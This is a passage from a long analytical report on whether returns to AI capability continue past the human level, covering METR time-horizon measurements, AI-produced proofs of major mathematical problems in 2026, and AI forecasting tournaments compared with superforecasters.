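Human level is hard to place on this scale. The professionals METR pays have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they start each task without knowing the project. An agent with a 40-hour horizon is therefore being compared with capable new recruits, who are well below the level of the best people. The scale also measures tasks in human working time, so a task that no person can finish has no length. The horizon has kept growing as agents took on work that would take a person days, but it can't show what happens to returns beyond the level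 of the best people.

### Disputes about the measurement

Statisticians have questioned whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equally large improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation from the data, and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, part of the early growth in the horizon required little added ability, while the more recent growth represents larger gains. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

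The human times are uncertain too. For 29 per cent of those tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. The problem is worst for the long tasks, which matter most. In January, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on the tasks it then had.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, worked out how much such errors could matter. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried and failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount leaves their growth rate unchanged. The trend could still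 be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the times for easy tasks. METR has not published the data needed to check this.

### How much did growing inputs buy?

A doubling time measures how fast models improve. The return on investment also depends on how much developers spent on that improvement, and their spending was growing exponentially too.

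Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared OpenAI's compute with the time horizon of its models between 2018 and 2025. They counted compute for experiments as well as for training final models. Compute and time horizon both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate, so ten times the compute came with about ten times the horizon, and marginal returns to compute were roughly constant.

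Part of that gain came from better algorithms. In the paper's model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, which researchers improve by running experiments that also take compute. The paper estimates that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At the time, the horizon was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3 times a year, and compute was growing about as fast. Together, these rates imply that with the algorithms held fixed, ten times the training compute would give about three times the horizon, an elasticity of about 0.5.

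To test this more directly, Whitfill and colleagues studied two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models that differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. Within each family, the horizon rose roughly as a power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. Some of that flattening disappeared once they accounted for the fact that developers had not increased the amount of training text along with model size. They call the evidence limited, and most of the horizons are estimates from other tests.

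If they are right, horizon growth will slow in proportion to any slowdown in compute growth. Halving the growth rate of compute would stretch a seven-month doubling time to 14 months. OpenAI projected that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. On that projection, agents would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach a one-month horizon at an 80 per cent success rate seven years later than if the simple trend continued.

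The model assumes that compute is the only input that limits better algorithms. When two quantities both grow steadily for seven years, we can't tell from that alone whether one caused the other, and the number of AI researchers was growing too. If AI systems can do much of the research themselves, algorithms could improve without a matching rise in compute, which the model doesn't allow for.

Progress has also been faster than the initial trend. A horizon of about 40 hours that doubled every 3.6 months would reach a working month during 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the faster pace to rapid early gains from reinforcement learning, and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. November's figures show no slowdown yet.

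### Shorter horizons inside the companies

Agents do much worse on the ordinary work of AI companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some results from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how the company's researchers use agents. Agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. So the 50 per cent horizon for this work is a few hours at most, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

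The gap is larger at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses METR's data and an index of other tests to estimate that the best models of September had an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend.

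If mistakes were independent, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of three hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of about one hour. The internal figures are much further apart, which suggests that many requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. The researcher may not have told the agent what they really wanted, or the agent may lack access to something it needs. If a fifth of requests were impossible for such reasons, even a perfect worker could complete only about 80 per cent of the shortest tasks. Naam's ratios are therefore a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating METR's chart to office work, but they exaggerate the difference in ability.

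METR's tasks also favour machines because a program can score them, and developers can use the same kind of scoring as a reward in reinforcement learning. The November update included some work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only current models, so repeated tests are needed to find out whether returns on such work are lower or models started from a lower level.

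### Right once and right every time

A model can have high average accuracy and still be surprisingly unreliable, even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. At least one of five earlier models had failed each original at least once, and at least three out of four people had solved it.

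The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best reached 92.4. One of the smaller models scored only 18.6 per cent, although it could nearly always produce at least one right answer in 16.

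If mistakes were independent, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61 per cent of the time. The actual figure is much higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions, as they did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. Errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of wrong answers. Extra reasoning is one of the main ways to improve answers, but it helped far less with visual perception than with text.

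Individuals answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that most people solved. The best models are therefore already more accurate than a typical person on a single try. The researchers did not ask the same people the same questions repeatedly, so nobody knows whether people would be more consistent than the models.

How much harm an unreliable model does depends on whether someone can recognise a wrong answer. For every family, each of the five best models gave at least one right answer in 16 tries. If a program can check each answer cheaply, a company can keep the right ones and so benefit from the model's best performance. Without such a check, the company will end up using some wrong answers, and the last few percentage points of accuracy may be worth more to it than all the earlier ones.

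## Mathematics: AI results past the limit of human achievement

A program can check a mathematical proof line by line, so a model that is often wrong can still do excellent mathematics as long as it is sometimes right. There is no sign that progress in mathematics slowed as AI systems caught up with the best mathematicians. It should have slowed if returns to intelligence ran out near the human level. It is much harder to find out how much each advance cost.

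### From school contests to famous problems

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Their scores were high enough for a gold medal, though five contestants solved all six. Contestants have nine hours for problems that already have short solutions, whereas a research problem can take years and may turn out to be hopeless.

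First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) and its earlier rounds test models on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so the answers can't have been available to any model. Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems in the June round. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which used the same model but let it consult a "council" of other models when it got stuck, solved six or seven. The totals are uncertain because it was unclear whether a journal would accept a few of the answers with minor revisions. The council system solved about two more problems, at what Howlett calls a significant cost, but with only ten problems that difference could easily be luck.

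In October, five newer systems had one attempt each at ten more problems. About 30 referees marked the answers without knowing who had written them, and gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Anthropic's entry left some problems unanswered. Even a perfect score on such a test would only match the people who set the problems, whose own proofs ran to 12 pages at most. No single mathematician could be expected to solve ten problems from so many fields, but the test can't measure ability beyond that of the mathematical community as a whole.

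AI companies began to solve problems that no one had solved before. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the first to 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the number grows barely faster than n. The model showed that it can grow faster than he guessed. OpenAI published ten more results on 1 August, the Navier–Stokes result on 8 September and hundreds of others on 6 October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) puts the October total at 377, while Williams gives 706. The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

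AI systems thus went from an olympiad gold medal to the most famous problem in mathematics in 16 months. Terence Tao won his olympiad gold medal in 1988, at 13, and the Fields Medal, the best-known prize for research mathematicians, 18 years later. But the advance was uneven, and a company's best result is a poor guide to how its models do on a typical problem. A few weeks after OpenAI's model settled an 80-year-old question, publicly available systems failed on at least three out of ten much smaller ones.

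### Navier–Stokes: infinite speed in a finite time

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure, friction and outside forces. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for each. One is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow under these equations always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call "blowing up".

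A simple calculation shows why blowup was hard to rule out. Suppose that a swirl of fluid repeatedly shrinks to half its width and doubles its speed. Each time, the energy per litre quadruples but the volume falls to an eighth, so the swirl's total energy halves. Each shrinking takes a quarter as long as the one before, because the fluid has half as far to go at twice the speed. If the first takes one second, all the later ones together take a third of a second, so the speed doubles infinitely many times within one and a third seconds. The fluid never runs out of energy, and friction grows only in proportion to the forces driving the flow. This doesn't prove that any solution of the equations behaves this way, and for decades nobody could settle whether one does.

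Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a case in which the equations blow up when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, which the prize rules allow. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), the company used 10,000 AI agents, and its unreleased model took 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the computing cost in the millions of dollars, probably more than the prize. If all the agents ran throughout, they ran for a total of 880,000 hours, at a few dollars an hour. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours.

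People had already come close. In 2022 Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou gave a computer-assisted proof that a fluid without friction can blow up beside a wall. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, later spent almost a year on related problems and had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI took a similar approach and sent its first prompt only after hearing of their work. Buckmaster had also put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He writes that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again whether the model had been trained on those sessions.

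OpenAI says it started the run because of rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Such a rumour is useful because it suggests that current methods can solve a problem. The 88 hours therefore cover only the last part of a long effort. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had relied heavily on Claude and Codex, so their progress doesn't show how soon people would have succeeded without AI. In November they published a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force.

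### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on, and it extends naturally to nearly all complex numbers. Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2.

These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a smooth formula, the integral of 1/ln(t). If Riemann was right, the difference is at most √x × ln(x) / (8π) for any x above 2,657. When x is a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million, and there are about 37.6 billion primes below x.

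Alpöge found a proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, according to the news agency IANS (2026). There seems to be no published figure for the computing it took.

Alpöge contributed more than a prompt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his note, in which he describes combining two ideas from a simplified problem and guiding Claude to the right setting for them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers less than six weeks, from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November, though he had been working with Claude for months. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that this proof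 seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide, unlike other recent AI results. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo, also at Stanford, had written without AI. If it were correct, a person would have independently reached the same result, and AI's advantage would seem to lie more in working faster than in proving things people can't. But within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Five days later, Mowshowitz wrote that, by Masullo's own account, it was far from ready. For now, it is not evidence that anyone was about to prove the hypothesis without AI.

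Experts had not expected the result. Tao said in October that AI could not yet tackle the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected one in 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, had given only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

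### What a list of solved problems leaves out

These results are strong evidence against a hard limit at the human frontier in mathematics, since AI systems, with varying amounts of human help, have gone past what the whole profession had achieved. But how returns to added intelligence change beyond that frontier depends on how much effort each success took, and companies publish very little about that.

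AI companies announce the problems their models solve but mostly don't report the ones they fail to solve. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem on a list of 1,000 will solve about ten. If the company runs the same model on 10,000 similar problems, it will have about 100 solutions to announce, although the model has not improved. Unless readers know how many problems were attempted, they can't tell whether the hundreds of results in October reflect a better model, a longer list or both.

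OpenAI's September run is a partial exception, because the company disclosed that it had tried all six open Millennium problems. It announced a solution to one. The Riemann hypothesis was among the other five, so a very large team of agents apparently failed on a problem that Alpöge and Claude solved ten weeks later. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the model, the expert guidance or the result that OpenAI had published in between.

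Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann proof removes another worry about selection. Until then, he writes, people could reasonably suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. This answers the worry well for that one problem, but it does not show how often models fail on problems of similar difficulty.

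Mathematical difficulty also has no natural unit, or even a rating system like the one in chess. Nobody can say whether the Riemann hypothesis is twice as hard as the Navier–Stokes problem or a hundred times as hard. How long a problem has been open depends on how many people worked on it, and METR's time horizon covers only tasks that people can finish.

The length of the proof is no better as a scale. Alpöge first said a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke, that the true length is about 60,000 pages, and that he expects most of them to prove unnecessary. Even with a good scale, OpenAI's rough estimate for Navier–Stokes would give only one point, which is too few to draw a curve.

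### Why cheap checking makes search pay

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador suggests that machines do well in mathematics because they can search through far more possibilities than a person could. He compares Claude's approach with the way Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. A proof is a path from what mathematicians already know to the theorem, and the hard part is finding it among all the paths that lead nowhere.

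Search alone has steeply diminishing returns. If each step of a proof has ten plausible continuations, a six-step proof takes up to a million trials, and every further step multiplies that by ten. The length of proof within reach therefore grows only with the logarithm of computing power. A model with enough judgement to narrow the ten continuations to five can search between eight and nine steps deep with the same million trials. Searching that far with all ten continuations would take about 380 times as many trials.

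Checking intermediate results helps even more. Finding a 60-step proof in one go could take 10^60 trials. If the searcher can divide it into ten parts of six steps each and confirm each part before going on, ten million trials are enough. Somebody still has to choose the right parts, and Alpöge's guidance may have mattered most there.

Checking also keeps mistakes from building up over a long piece of work. The Riemann proof consists of 175,187 files. If a model had a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each file right, the chance that all the files were right without any checking would be about one in 10^76. With a checker, the model only has to rewrite the one file in 1,000 that fails.

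Checking a proof takes much less work than discovering one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every file compiled without errors and that one independent program accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. According to Howlett, human referees usually need six months or more to check an ordinary proof.

A proof checker is useful only if it checks the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed this in about a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been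 formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

These checks establish the theorem but do not test any explanation that comes with it. A paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which Torres summarises, shows that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match its written proof. A reader who trusts the written argument because the Lean version passed could be misled.

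Automatic checking also makes practice easy. A company can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward it whenever a proof passes, without waiting for experiments, much as a chess program learns from games against itself. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a wedding plan can't be tested in advance.

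### New ideas and human understanding

In March, Tao said that mathematicians valued problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving them would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Zador writes that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. The proof may well contain new connections. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

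Zador tried to measure this breadth by using Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was the broadest. Its steps were spread over about 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between steps joined different fields. Both figures were higher than for three theorems that people had proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The method is crude because it relies largely on file names, and Zador is not a mathematician. If Alpöge is right that most of the proof is unnecessary, a shorter version might be narrower.

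Breadth matters for the returns curve because it suggests that AI may be working through a backlog. Specialists rarely know several distant fields well, so there could be many open problems that can be solved by combining existing results. A model trained on the literature of all these fields would solve those problems quickly, then slow down as they ran out. But each new theorem adds to the results that can be combined. OpenAI's October result became the starting point for the Riemann proof within days, so new results may also be adding to the backlog.

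The return looks much smaller when measured by human understanding rather than by the number of questions settled. Tao ranked three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof last because it exists only in Lean. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's note "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, but thought extracting its ideas would take years. A mathematician reading ten pages a day would need more than 16 years to read 60,000 pages.

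Some go further and deny that such a result is much of an achievement. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and follow and that gives them insight. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can claim to understand the proof and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The objection about certainty is weak, because several independent programs have checked every step, which is more than referees can do for most long proofs.

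The complaint about understanding is fair. Models can produce theorems faster than people can absorb them, so further investment in proving may add little to what mathematicians understand until people or models get better at explaining proofs. A proof that nobody follows is still of some use. Hundreds of papers and books explore what would be true if the Riemann hypothesis were, and their conclusions no longer depend on an assumption. But mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades, and they mostly wanted a proof for the ideas in it.

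## Forecasting world events: how much can be known in advance

Nobody can check a forecast until the event happens or fails to happen, whereas a computer can check a proof in minutes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will stop near the human level at forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed matters greatly. But they think many other areas have a high irreducible error, meaning "unavoidable error due to the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", and that people are already close to that limit. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people who work in teams and use simple automated tools. Unlike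 Chollet's bound on learning efficiency, this limit applies to results, so a machine could not overcome it with more speed, memory or copies.

### The two parts of a forecaster's error

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses. Someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

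Suppose that 70 per cent is the best estimate anyone could make from the available information. Such candidates win seven times in ten, so the forecaster averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. A second forecaster who gives the same candidates 90 per cent averages 0.25. If q is the best possible estimate and p is the forecast, then

average score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the reducible error. The overconfident forecaster has an irreducible error of 0.21 and a reducible error of 0.04. The total is 0.25, which is no better than the score of someone who says 50 per cent every time.

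Nobody can observe q for an election, so we can measure only a forecaster's total error, even if the forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose that half of the candidates given a 70 per cent chance really have a 95 per cent chance and the other half have 45 per cent. The first forecaster's predictions still come true 70 per cent of the time. But someone who could tell the two groups apart would have an average error of about 0.15, so part of the error that looked irreducible came from the first forecaster's ignorance.

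Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones soon ruled out a collision. Narayanan and Kapoor think further observation is much less likely to remove the uncertainty behind an analyst's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade.

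*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that people can't tell how random the world is from their own limited understanding of it. People had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy in predicting protein structures before AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. This is a good reason not to treat a human plateau as a natural limit. But a protein's structure depends mostly on its sequence, which biologists already had, while the information that decides next year's election may not exist yet.

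### From a clear human lead to a statistical tie

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions in the 1980s and found that specialists did little better than chance. He later identified a small group with real skill, the superforecasters. He is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters.

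ForecastBench turns Brier scores into an index by taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. Always saying 50 per cent gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning. Even the typical superforecaster therefore scores closer to 50 than to 100. The index doesn't show how many of the remaining 31 points anyone could gain.

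The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind tied with superforecasters in July 2026. Luck could easily account for the differences between them. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

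Half of ForecastBench's questions concern data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first named one to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions too. The institute still thought its results indicated parity rather than an AI lead.

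Metaculus makes a more direct comparison in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. Ten of its professional forecasters answer the same questions as a team of the ten best bots, which Metaculus picks by their results on other questions. The bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the bots gave the outcome 45 per cent and the humans gave it 50, the bots score −10.5.

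| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' typical shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 0.3% |

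The figures up to spring come from Metaculus, and the summer figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which Metaculus published on 1 December. The summer interval is a rough calculation from the p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93 times in 100.

The best individual people still did better than the bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and two bots finished ahead of the tenth. In summer, four professionals beat every bot. The spring professionals also did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

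Bots have been doing well in open competition too. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) withdrew his claim from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind after Preseen, an AI forecasting company he works with, came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating them. In November, Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

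Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since a tie is not a meaningful lead. But the bots closed the gap in about a year, and it would be odd if their progress had stopped just as they caught up.

### Old human forecasts and borrowed market prices

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Teams also tend to outperform individuals. Because the AI systems now answer different questions from the superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

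The questions may also favour machines. One "market" question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some people add that AI developers get many attempts. With hundreds of entries, the top one probably benefited from luck as well as skill.

A more serious objection is that models may be copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench gives each entrant the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens costs 36 cents, traders are in effect giving the event a 36 per cent chance. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

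Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a forecaster would do by simply repeating the price. The answer was an index of 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. The institute's own test models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, so without it they were hardly better than someone who always says 50 per cent. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. (The superforecasters had seen the prices too.)

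A system that copies the market price can only be as accurate as the market, however much computing power it gets. Its scores would therefore level off near the human level even if world events were far more predictable than people think.

The *Financial Times* found something like this when it tested an AI system's forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market, and its written explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100 per cent while the market was in the low 90s. This one example is weak evidence, because the market's Brier score on that question was already below 0.01.

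FutureEval avoids most of these problems. The professionals are forecasting now, they can see and discuss one another's answers, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. They also get three days for each question, while the bots get an hour and a half. But the questions resolve within months, so the result may not hold for events years away. The bots can also still look up prices on public prediction markets.

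### Plateau or crossing

If people are already near the irreducible error, AI scores should level off about where they are now, and if not, the scores should keep rising. Either way, we would expect AI and people to tie at some point, so a tie can't tell us which is true.

The change from spring to summer is also weak evidence. The rise from −1.25 to −0.26 could easily be luck (p = 0.784), and it fits a plateau as well as it fits steady improvement. In spring, 99 questions gave a margin of error of about ±3.6 points. Reducing that to one point would take roughly 1,300 questions. At a hundred questions a season, Metaculus would need 13 seasons, and by then the bots would be different systems. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should remove the problem of the old human forecasts, though a small sample would leave the same uncertainty.

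A more direct way to look for a plateau is to give a system more thinking time and see whether it improves. Metaculus did this in spring with eight models, each in a standard version and one that reasoned for longer. The version that reasoned for longer scored higher in all eight pairs. With extra reasoning, for instance, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against other bots, compared with 4.6 without it. These models clearly still had errors that more reasoning could reduce, but they were well below the professionals' level, and the best of them finished only 18th among the bots. The experiment would be more informative with the leading systems.

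Adding forecasters soon stops helping. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and somewhat better than the top bot alone. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten, partly because the extra bots were weaker. Averaging also cancels only the mistakes that differ between forecasters, so their shared mistakes and the irreducible error remain.

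De Neufville gives other reasons to think AI systems have not reached the limit of their forecasting accuracy. They can't open some web pages that people can read, and they occasionally misuse probability or become too confident in their own reasoning. Developers can probably fix some of this. AI systems can also do research that people skip because it would take too long. Preseen's agent, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. The facts in those documents were available, so some of the error of a forecaster who missed them was reducible. It is still unclear how much accuracy such research adds on average.

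### How much room is there above the best people?

In 2010, Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues published some of the best evidence for a nearby limit. They compared how well prediction markets and simple statistical models forecast American football games and films' box-office takings. The football model used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record. The markets' typical error (root mean squared) was about 3 per cent smaller than the simple model's for football and 6 per cent smaller for films. Reeves has since argued that forecasting may have little room for improvement. If thousands of traders with money at stake can hardly beat a simple formula, most of the remaining error could be chance.

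In the Astral Codex Ten essay that compares forecasting with chess, Alexander answers that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to make teams more equal, since nobody would watch a sport whose winner was obvious. The football markets' gain over the simple model was also half as large as the gain from knowing the teams' records. For films, the simple model already included the number of screens a film would open on and how often people searched for it online, which distinguish a Disney blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

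Goel and colleagues had anticipated the point about equal teams. They looked separately at games between winning and losing teams and found that the markets' advantage was still small. Alexander finds this unconvincing because political questions are plainly more predictable. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a constant forecast of 50 per cent by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the football markets.

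That comparison shows that the football result can't be used to set a limit on political forecasting, but it doesn't show how much better than the professionals a forecaster could do. The professionals may do better on political questions because many of those questions are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

Alexander then makes three guesses about the ceiling, which he calls anchors. He uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, and a perfect forecaster 100. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores −20. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. Each anchor assumes that the best possible AI will beat the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it.

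| Size of the AI's eventual lead | Ceiling | Average probability it gives to what happens, when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's lead over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Machines' lead over people in chess | 85 | 62% |

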